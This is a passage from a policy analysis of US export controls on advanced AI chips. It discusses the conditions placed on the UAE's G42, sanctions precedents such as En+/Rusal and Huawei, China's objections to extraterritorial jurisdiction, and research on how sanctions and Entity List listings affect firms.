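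BIS does not define "U.S. company," and export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares or put its most sensitive work in a separate unit with its own American board. Morrison Foerster interprets the phrase as "U.S.-headquartered" in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story published in the Hindustan Times. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that G42 held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. G42 has declined to comment on its plans.

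Selling a majority to American owners would improve enforcement the most. The owners could dismiss the managers, and American courts could order the company to hand over records from Abu Dhabi. Incorporating in the United States alone might give the courts power over the company but would leave Tahnoon in charge. Either change could also lead BIS to move G42 to the list of American companies, whose approvals cover their subsidiaries and have no expiry date. BIS would then lose the leverage it now has from regularly renewing G42's approval.

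G42 would lose some of its customers by making the change. In January 2026, it launched a service that lets governments run AI on its infrastructure while keeping "full legal authority and control" over their data (G42, 2026). American courts can order American companies to hand over data held anywhere. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the service's main selling point.

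### What the conditions can verify

BIS has far better access in Abu Dhabi than in Guangzhou. It has an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 says it has opened its sites to American checks. How much this helps depends on what G42 might do wrong.

If 400 of G42's 35,000 chips were taken away on a truck, an inspector could count the chips that remained, and location checks might raise the alarm sooner. It would be harder to detect a Chinese company renting 400 chips through a firm registered in Singapore, because all the chips would be in the right place and the logs would show a paying customer from Singapore. Software that monitors for very large training runs might not flag a customer using about 1% of the chips, even though 400 chips of this generation exceed the 12 million TPP limit in the November rule. Only a careful check on the Singapore firm's owners would reveal the problem,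 and G42 carries out that check itself.

In a third case, an Emirati government agency runs a job on G42's chips and gives the results to a Chinese partner. The logs would show an approved user doing ordinary work. If the missile report is accurate, the technology that went to Huawei was software, so no system for tracking chips would have caught the transfer.

Tahnoon's two positions make this harder. If BIS suspected a breach, it would ask the Emirati government for help, and Tahnoon, as national security adviser, would have a large say in the answer. He might also learn from the American questions what Washington had detected and missed. An employee who reported a forbidden customer would be acting against the interests of one of the country's most powerful officials.

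Yet his position probably explains why G42 could meet some of the conditions so quickly. A private company might have argued with its shareholders for years about throwing out $150 million of equipment, but Tahnoon could decide to do it himself. He also agreed to outside compliance checks, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. Conditions work well on him when they concern something an outsider can see, such as a Huawei server in a rack, but they are much weaker when the evidence comes from people who answer to him.

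The July rule also weakened the link between the conditions and the chips, because the government can attach reporting duties to an export license, but a chip that G42 buys without a license comes with no such duties. The rule does not mention the assurance framework or the secure environment. BIS kept its restrictions on forbidden users and uses, so selling to a blacklisted company is still illegal. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said it "makes no sense" to expect the company to relax its security now, and that it would still implement the system it had designed with American advice, according to The National. This is only the operator's promise, though the renewal date gives the company a reason to keep it.

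### En+ and Rusal

The US Treasury demanded much more from a Russian owner in 2019. In April 2018 it had imposed blocking sanctions on Oleg Deripaska, a businessman close to the Kremlin, and on companies he controlled, including the energy and metals group En+ and its subsidiary Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers. Aluminum prices jumped, and Treasury repeatedly postponed the deadline for customers to stop dealing with the companies. In December 2018 it told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on En+ and Rusal in return for changes to their ownership and management, and it did so in January 2019.

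Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to just under 45%, which took the group below the 50% threshold in Treasury's sanctions rules. He could vote no more than 35% of the shares. Eight of the 12 directors of En+ had to be independent of him, and half the board had to be American or British. Rusal replaced its chairman and gave independent directors a majority on its board. Both companies accepted continuing audits and had to certify their compliance to Treasury, which could sanction them again. Deripaska stayed under sanctions.

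| | G42 | Humain | En+ and Rusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gained | Chips without a license | Chips under license | An end to blocking sanctions |
| Change of ownership | Microsoft's minority stake; talks about a sale | None known | Deripaska's stake in En+ cut to just under 45% |
| Position of the powerful owner | Still chairman and controlling shareholder | Crown prince still chairman | Off both boards, with limited votes |
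| Reporting to Washington | Terms not public | Terms not public | Audits and certificates to Treasury |
| End date | April 6, 2027 | None announced | None, but Treasury can restore sanctions |

The House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions despite the deal, and 57 senators voted the same way, three short of the 60 they needed. The New York Times then reported that a confidential document showed Deripaska, his relatives, a foundation he had set up and VTB, a Russian state bank, together keeping a majority of En+. It also reported that the deal would free him from large debts. If so, he had lost formal control, but people and institutions likely to be friendly to him held the deciding stake. In April 2019 Rusal announced a $200 million investment in a planned aluminum mill in Kentucky, the home state of the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, who had opposed the effort to keep the sanctions.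 Critics saw the investment as a reward, which McConnell denied.

Even this criticized arrangement was stricter than G42's. Treasury named the owner, capped his votes and changed the boards before it lifted sanctions on the companies, whereas G42 got its chips while Tahnoon still controlled it. The case also weakens the claim that punishment uses up the enforcing state's leverage. Treasury imposed sanctions first, then lifted them in exchange for changes it probably could not have won by offering new business. This worked because Rusal needed foreign customers and dollar payments. An operator that sells computing power mainly at home, in yuan, would gain much less from such a deal.

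### Interests on the enforcing side

Conditions give Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop chip exports to G42, and many Americans would lose money if it did. Nvidia would lose sales, and Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and has put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. EnterpriseAM points out that these ties give the administration a strong incentive to keep allowing the exports. If Washington threatened to cut off the American chips G42 depends on, G42 could therefore expect help from American companies with a financial interest in it.

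Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started, for $500 million. Trump later reported $263 million in 2025 income from the sale. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives, and he called the July rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the committee, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

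Nobody has shown that the investment secured the rule, and G42 had been seeking American chips since the Biden administration. But the conflict of interest would still matter at renewal. If BIS extended G42's approval in April 2027 without publishing its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the company had passed a security review or benefited from political connections.

### The host as an ally in war

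The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials again asked for better export status, going directly to the White House, and had more success this time, according to the Wall Street Journal. In the introduction to the July rule, BIS praises the UAE's part in the war. G42 could not get an American license under the new agreement in October 2025. In November it could buy up to 35,000 chips, and by the following July it could buy as many as it could pay for.

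Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure. BIS replies that the UAE has an effective system of export controls and has committed itself to preventing diversion. Even if that is true, a host state that is useful enough in a war can evidently get conditions relaxed for reasons unrelated to the operator's conduct, and it could probably get a breach forgiven for the same reasons.

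Under the July rule, BIS can still let G42's approval lapse in April 2027 without proving a violation, but G42 would keep the chips it had already received.

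## The case against outside enforcement

G42 accepted American conditions because it wanted American chips. China Telecom has made no such promise, and the Chinese government says Washington has no right to tell Chinese companies what they may do outside the United States. Nvidia says it obeys the controls but opposes many of them, arguing that there is very little diversion and that the controls give the Chinese market to its rivals. People often treat these as one objection, but the first is about whether the United States has the authority to make the rules and the second is about whether the rules are useful, so either could be right without the other.

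### Whose law applies

On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Long-arm jurisdiction is the ministry's usual term for a country applying its own law to people and companies abroad. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and Global Times reported that it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries also said the rule went against an understanding between the two governments, a complaint that doesn't depend on who has jurisdiction.

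These statements contain little legal reasoning, but a lawyer could supply it. A country's law normally binds people on its territory and its own citizens and companies elsewhere. Suppose China Telecom buys a server in Guangzhou from a Chinese reseller that got it from a company in Malaysia. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan. Neither party to the last sale is American, and none of it takes place in the United States. China has signed no treaty that obliges it to prevent the sale. The closest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls, but its members make no legally binding commitments and China isn't a member. The sale is also legal in China, so Chinese officials have no violation to punish. Washington is asking them to enforce a foreign law that they had no part in writing.

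America's allies made much the same argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that relied on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law gives a country no power over people abroad merely because they have its products. A Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban, and Reagan lifted the ban that November.

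The United States replies that it controls its own goods and technology wherever they go. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the factories that make them use American tools. The US government lets both leave the country on conditions, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go to Huawei instead. BIS defended the November rule in these terms, saying it wants to spread American technology while "ensuring that sensitive technologies are not exploited" against US security (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

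The reply has some support in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to make laws about conduct abroad. On that view, BIS can't search a data center in Guangzhou, but Congress may outlaw the use of a smuggled chip there. Most lawyers now think a state needs a real connection to conduct abroad before it can regulate it, and they disagree about whether a chip's American design is enough.

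The strength of the reply depends on what the United States wants to do. The United States needs no authority over China Telecom to stop American companies from supplying it, so BIS could put China Telecom on the Entity List even if the company had broken no law that bound it. Telling a Taiwanese server maker whom it may sell to requires a stronger claim to authority, and so does prosecuting a Chinese manager for using a chip that his company bought from a third party. An ordinary seller's contract conditions usually don't bind whoever buys the goods next. The claim is weakest when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips stay there and Washington is regulating a service that one foreign company sells to another.

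Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the November rule turned domestic export controls into "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure." He took its exemption for eligible American companies as evidence of a commercial motive. BIS could answer that American companies are easier to audit and prosecute, though the exemption also helps them win customers.

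China has made the same kind of claim. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licenses to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. It suspended the rule a month later as part of the trade truce. The announcement makes it hard for Beijing to argue that such rules are always illegitimate, but it doesn't make China Telecom subject to American law.

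Calling China Telecom a "violator" without saying whose rule it broke takes Washington's side, because the word implies a duty to obey. Iran signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors who find undeclared uranium can accuse it of breaking its own promise. G42 would also break a promise if it knowingly rented chips to a forbidden customer. But China Telecom may have broken US law, and any other government that Washington asks for help has to decide whether it accepts that US law applies. Malaysia has partly avoided the question. It said in November that it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, but Global News reported that it was investigating whether companies' re-exports of chips complied with Malaysian law.

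### How much leaks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave up his earlier denials of smuggling on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. But House members who had questioned him two days earlier said he did not know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*.

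Nvidia's figure of less than half of one percent comes from court cases, which include only the smuggling that investigators caught. Even that share could mean 50,000 chips. If those were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, they would have as much computing power as about 140,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, at roughly 12,800 TPP each. That is about a quarter of the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

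Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* calls it "frankly absurd" to think that smuggled chips could power an industry of China's size. This is probably true of the industry as a whole, but a few leading developers could use smuggled chips for their most demanding training. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. The researchers found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Jagran Josh's *Nvidia Chips Row*, the foreign ministry said it was not aware of the "specific details" when reporters asked about Huang's admission.

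If Nvidia is right that very little leaks, the controls are working, which is a reason to keep them unless they cause harm elsewhere. Nvidia's case against them therefore depends on its claims about the market.

### Who shut Nvidia out of China

Huang has said that the controls cut Nvidia's share of China's data-center AI chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to The Indian Express. The strongest argument against the China hawks, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that Nvidia's absence gives Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and improve its chips.

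Nvidia has lost a lot in China, though less than Huang's description suggests. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and still had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28%. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. None of the H200s that Washington had approved for China had shipped by May, so most of the 678,000 were probably weaker models.

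Beijing is also keeping Nvidia chips out of China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is more chips than Huawei delivered in six months, and each H200 is more powerful on paper than Huawei's 910C. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

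Huang's supporters can reply that American controls drove Beijing to favor local chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that officials began pushing companies toward them after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the first controls in 2022, so lifting the controls would probably reopen only part of the market.

The cost to Nvidia is also hard to see in its total sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who briefly ran the company between Huang's resignation in November and his rehiring by the board, said the rule would not affect total revenue because customers elsewhere were already waiting for the chips.

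### What Chinese factories can make

Other critics worry more about how long the controls can last than about Nvidia's sales. They argue that each blocked sale gives a Chinese operator another reason to buy Chinese chips, and that once Chinese factories can meet its needs, withholding American chips will give Washington no leverage.

China's output of AI chips has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, or 41% of the market, about half of them from Huawei. IDC put the combined market share of Huawei and four smaller Chinese suppliers at 47% for the first half of 2026. Morgan Stanley expects domestic chips to cover about 76% of demand by 2030.

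Manufacturing limits China's supply of AI chips. Chinese chip designers compete for production slots at SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, which ran at over 93% of capacity in 2025. SMIC's best stable process is roughly equivalent to 7 nanometers, several generations behind TSMC's. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. ServerNews reports that he conceded the chips are less powerful than imported ones and that Huawei can't make enough of them even for China. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in 2028, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, the amount Nvidia already puts in its Rubin chips.

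If Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, shutting Nvidia out won't increase Huawei's output much until SMIC expands. Supporters of enforcement can therefore accept that chip controls create demand for Huawei's chips and still defend them, because separate controls on chipmaking machines limit how many Huawei can supply.

The controls may have had a more lasting effect on software. Developers used to avoid Chinese chips partly because they had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's chip unit says leading AI laboratories care much less about CUDA than they did two years ago, and DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use. Developers who have moved their programs would have less reason to return to Nvidia if Washington eased the controls.

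China Telecom has made that change itself. It says it trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. On paper, that cluster has the computing power of about 6,600 H100s, nearly nine times the limit in the November rule. Because the 910C is good at multiplying large matrices but has limited memory and is slower at other calculations, the engineers gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which sped up training by about 10%. If the company's own figures are accurate, it can already train a fairly large model without Nvidia chips. It says it is training models with trillions of parameters the same way.

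### What state telecom companies are ordering

The biggest server orders are easy to mistake for purchases of AI chips. In June 2026 China Telecom named the winners of a contract for 40,000 servers with a budget of up to 11.55 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), Liu (2026) reported in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*. The tender required domestic equipment throughout, and companies linked to Huawei's Kunpeng processors won about 70% of it by value, according to UDN's *華為鯤鵬奪伺服器大單*. But Kunpeng chips are general-purpose processors, which compete with Intel's processors rather than with Nvidia's AI chips.

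| Company | Order or plan | What it is for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 40,000 servers, 2026–27 | General computing | Chinese companies, mostly linked to Huawei |
| China Mobile | Nearly 63,000 servers, April 2026 | General computing | Over 40,000 use the Arm design, as Kunpeng does |
| China Unicom | 87,000 servers, 2025 | General computing | Mostly Huawei and Hygon designs |
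| China Telecom | 5,248 servers, 2026 | AI | Winners not yet named |
| China Mobile | Over 100 billion yuan, 2027 | AI | Not announced |

Global Times presents China Telecom's order for 5,248 AI servers as a test of Chinese hardware. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 42,000 chips, but how many will be Chinese won't be known until China Telecom names the winners. A Chinese label isn't always reliable. Light Reading noted in 2024 that Powerleader, one winner of a China Mobile order, had become notorious for a "new" processor that turned out to be a rebadged Intel chip.

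Plans for AI computing are much larger than the orders so far. China Mobile expects to double its AI computing capacity in each of the next two years (Li 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*). Its budget of over 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) is more than the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in all of 2026, though some of the money will go on other equipment. Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on data centers that China Mobile and China Telecom would mostly run, with Huawei supplying most of the chips, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. If Chinese factories can't keep up, the telecom companies will have to build more slowly, ask Beijing for exceptions or buy from smugglers.

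### Three million weaker cards

Private Chinese companies are still trying to buy from Nvidia. In October 2026, the Indian Express carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that is weaker than the H200, and Nvidia is still allowed to sell it to China. The buyers want it mainly to run finished models, which generally takes less computing power than training them. A year earlier, major Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card because they thought it was too expensive for what it did and hoped Washington would allow better ones.

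The orders probably exaggerate the demand. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, and buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need. At those rates the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Even so, they wouldn't offer $11,400 each for reduced-capability cards if Chinese suppliers could meet their needs, since they have access to Huawei's chips and Alibaba has its own chip business. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China."

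None of the three is state-owned. A supply cutoff can still hurt Alibaba, a national champion that wants American chips and can't get enough chips of any kind. Alibaba says, however, that it expects to train most of its future models entirely on Chinese chips. A cutoff would hurt China Telecom much less. Giving up enforcement would not win it back as a customer either, because its largest server tender this year was open only to Chinese equipment.

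## Whether listings and sanctions change what a state-backed company does

China Telecom's switch to Chinese servers suggests that losing American supplies will hurt it less each year. Yet in 2018 a US supply ban took less than a month to halt most of the business of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment with state-owned shareholders. People who favor punishment would like to do the same to a cloud operator, but that would require a ban that hurts the company even when its government supports it, and a US government that will keep the ban in place until it gets something in return.

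### State support in Russia

The most detailed evidence on the first point comes from Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned hundreds of companies, from banks to arms makers. Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, matched the sanctions lists to a commercial database of company accounts. They followed 545 sanctioned companies and their subsidiaries from 2012 to 2016, along with about 78,000 other companies, nearly all from the same countries and industries. They compared changes in revenue, assets and staff at sanctioned companies with those at unsanctioned companies in the same line of business. Oil prices also collapsed in 2014, but that hurt both groups of oil companies, so the comparison removes most of the effect of the collapse.

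Sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their employees relative to unsanctioned ones. The sanctions also made them about three percentage points more likely to close or go bankrupt, a large increase given that fewer than 1% of the unsanctioned companies did so each year.

Ahn and Ludema then checked whether the Russian government had protected the companies it needed most. They combined three official lists of companies that Moscow considered important to national security, the economy or the banking system. Of the 374 companies listed, 40 were under sanctions. According to a presentation with the same title (Ahn 2022), being on one of the lists offset the entire average loss of revenue and about half the loss of assets and jobs. The government helped with contracts, loan guarantees, fresh capital and tax breaks. About a month after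 sanctions hit Bank Rossiya, for example, the government gave it the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market.

Ahn estimates that the sanctions cost their targets about $95 billion and that protecting the strategic ones cost another $77 billion, for a total of 7.5% of Russia's economic output in 2013. He counts this as a success because the government had to pay to protect its companies, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a bullet has done some good if it makes the enemy buy an expensive bulletproof vest. This makes sense if the aim is to weaken Russia, but it is less useful if the aim is to make China Telecom stop hosting smuggled chips, because the managers who decide what to host would barely feel the penalty.

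The study may overstate the protection. Ahn and Ludema used versions of the three lists from early 2015, about a year after the first sanctions, so the Russian government may have added some companies because sanctions had already hurt them. Many of the largest Russian companies faced only limits on long-term borrowing and certain technology, which were meant to hurt slowly, so some of the forty may have done well because their sanctions were mild.

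A larger study found even stronger protection. *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost* (Nigmatulina, 2022) used data on more than 600,000 Russian companies and found that the sanctioned ones ended up with 35% more capital and 21% more revenue relative to the rest. Another version of the paper estimates that sanctioned state-owned companies gained 60% more capital. The two studies differ on whether the average sanctioned company shrank, perhaps because they cover different years and comparison groups. In both, the government helped the companies it cared about, which would probably include a state-owned data center operator.

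### What a state can't replace

Ahn and Ludema's model shows what this help can't do. In the model, a company makes its product from many inputs, and sanctions take away some of the foreign ones. Its cost of making one unit, which starts at 1, then rises:

unit cost = n^(−1 / (ξ − 1))

Here n is the share of inputs the company can still get, and ξ (always more than 1) measures how easily it can replace one input with another. Output is proportional to unit cost raised to the power −σ, where σ measures how sharply customers cut back when prices rise. Suppose a company loses a fifth of its inputs, so n is 0.8, and σ is 3.

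| How easily other inputs can stand in | Unit cost | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (ξ = 3) | Up 12% | Down 28% |
| With difficulty (ξ = 1.5) | Up 56% | Down 74% |

In the model, the same ban cuts output by more than twice as much if the lost inputs are hard to replace. State aid covers the company's losses but doesn't supply the missing inputs, so output falls just as much. Beijing could likewise refund every yuan a listed cloud operator lost, and the operator would still be short of chips unless it could smuggle them or buy Chinese ones.

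The Russian data support this only in part. Ahn and Ludema used employment as a stand-in for output, and strategic companies avoided about half of the job losses that other sanctioned companies had. The aid may have preserved some production, or the government may only have paid companies to keep workers on.

The bans on goods imposed on Russia after its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are a better test because they targeted inputs directly. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian imports of the banned products fell by 27% through 2023, even though traders rerouted many of them through third countries. Companies that had relied on those imports produced 14% less. Companies in the military supply chain had similar losses, so Moscow couldn't fully protect its arms makers even though it badly wanted to. But losing 14% of its computing power would inconvenience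 a cloud operator without putting it in serious trouble.

### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, did a similar study for China. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with unlisted companies in the same industries, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after BIS listed them, the companies' revenue fell by 58% on average, their assets by 36% and their staff by 33%. The fall in revenue was 35% in the first year and 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only companies that BIS listed before 2020.

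These effects are large, but they may not apply to a company like China Telecom. The average listed company in the study had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) and some 640 employees. China Telecom's revenue is more than 500 billion yuan, over 700 times as much. The main estimates also don't separate state-owned companies from private ones, so they can't show whether Beijing protects state-owned companies as Moscow did.

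Albertson and colleagues included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which left out any that closed quickly. Among the rest, they found that listing had no significant effect on solvency. The companies drew down their cash, cut staff and kept operating. The study measured how much they shrank, but not whether any of them stopped the conduct that got them listed. A server maker that loses half its revenue can still sell to the army, and may depend on the army more than before.

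Studies of how listings and sanctions affect innovation have mixed results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listed manufacturers raised the intensity of their research spending by about 17% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, and that the effect was stronger at state-owned companies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase between 2015 and 2022. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that sanctioned companies produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. A company could spend more on research and get less out of it, so these results may conflict less than they seem to. The stronger effect at state-owned companies suggests that Beijing, like Moscow, spends money on its own companies when Washington lists them.

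### The supercomputing centers

China's national supercomputing centers are the closest precedent for listing a state-owned cloud because they are state-run and provide computing time to universities, companies and government bodies. In February 2015, BIS listed the centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, along with the National University of Defense Technology, which had built their machines. The Guangzhou center had the world's fastest computer at the time, Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips and ran at 33.9 petaflops (quadrillions of high-precision calculations a second). The US government also refused Intel a license to supply the chips for an upgrade.

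The university designed its own chip to replace Intel's, and by 2018, roughly three years later than planned, the upgraded Tianhe-2 was running at 61.4 petaflops. In June 2016, the center in Wuxi, which BIS had not listed, unveiled a machine called Sunway TaihuLight that ran at 93 petaflops on Chinese-designed processors. Chinese engineers had been developing those processors for years before 2015, so the ban can't have created them, though it probably made officials more willing to rely on them. Many people nonetheless took TaihuLight as proof that the ban had backfired.

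In April 2021 BIS added seven more organizations, including the Wuxi center and three chip designers. TSMC stopped making chips for one of the designers, Phytium. By then the successor to TaihuLight was well advanced, and in November 2021 a team using it won the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the main awards in supercomputing. Its operators did not enter it in the public ranking of the world's fastest computers, which makes it hard to tell how much the 2021 listings slowed later projects.

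The makers of these machines still used some American parts. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that in March 2025 BIS listed four companies for supporting Sugon, a supercomputer maker it had listed in 2019, with Intel and Nvidia hardware, Microsoft software and manufacturing. One of the four, Nettrix, was practically the same business as Sugon. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* cites a New York Times report that Sugon's leaders formed Nettrix after the 2019 listing, using Sugon's technology and customers. BIS listed Nettrix more than five years after it listed Sugon.

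The centers lost time and probably money, but they kept doing the work that Washington objected to. Years after BIS listed the defense university, it was still able to order the 474-server cluster that WireScreen found in its procurement records.

### Inspur and its American affiliate

The provincial government of Shandong controls Inspur, China's largest server maker. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* describes Inspur as the country's leading provider of cloud computing and big data services. BIS listed the parent group in March 2023. Because the listing did not cover subsidiaries, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with them, according to TechRepublic. The main server subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address to about two kilometers from the parent's. The subsidiary's revenue grew from about 66 billion yuan in 2023 to about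 115 billion in 2024.

BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. Inspur Electronic Information still reported revenue of about 80 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, almost double that of a year earlier. The figure shows that the company was far from a crisis that would make it negotiate with Washington. It doesn't show that the listing had no effect, because Chinese internet companies were buying AI servers as fast as they could and Inspur may have been using up parts it had bought before the listing.

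Inspur had an affiliate in California, Aivres, which used to carry the Inspur name. The Entity List restricts exports to foreign companies, and Nvidia isn't exporting when it sells to a company in California. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, in which Inspur held about a third, had sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian phone company. Indosat was to rent them to INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai.

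At the time, no rule clearly forbade the deal. The November 2026 rule would require a license for it, because 2,300 chips of that generation amount to more than 80 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. But that requirement would apply because the customer was Chinese, regardless of the seller. Bringing back the Affiliates Rule wouldn't make Aivres a listed company, since Inspur owns less than half of it and the rule covers only foreign companies.

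### Huawei

Huawei, which its employees formally own, is China's most important national champion in technology. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Its revenue still rose that year and again in 2020, to about 890 billion yuan. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and its suppliers could still sell it many goods made outside the United States.

In August 2020 BIS extended its authority to almost any chip made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company the next month. Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, in November because it could not get enough parts. In 2021 its revenue fell by 29%, partly because it had sold Honor. Huawei had worked around the loss of most of the American sellers cut off by the original listing, but not the loss of TSMC.

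Washington made large exceptions to its restrictions. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 301 licenses, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a snapshot of licenses doesn't show what the companies actually received or whether the policy worked. The policy mostly allowed less advanced goods, which let American suppliers keep selling to Huawei but also made the restrictions less damaging to the company.

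Huawei recovered, releasing a phone in 2023 with an advanced chip made by SMIC and bringing its revenue back above its 2019 level by 2024. It now competes with Nvidia for the Chinese AI market. Some of that progress came from TSMC parts that Sophgo had obtained for it. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that Huawei's next AI chip would probably be a step backward because Chinese factories would have to make all of it. He took this as proof that the controls worked.

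The controls may have held Huawei's chips back, but the listing failed to change the company's behavior. Huawei never accepted American supervision, and it put its money into suppliers that the US government couldn't restrict. Those suppliers now serve other Chinese data centers too, so punishing Huawei has made it easier for the next company to withstand a ban.

### Sberbank's cloud

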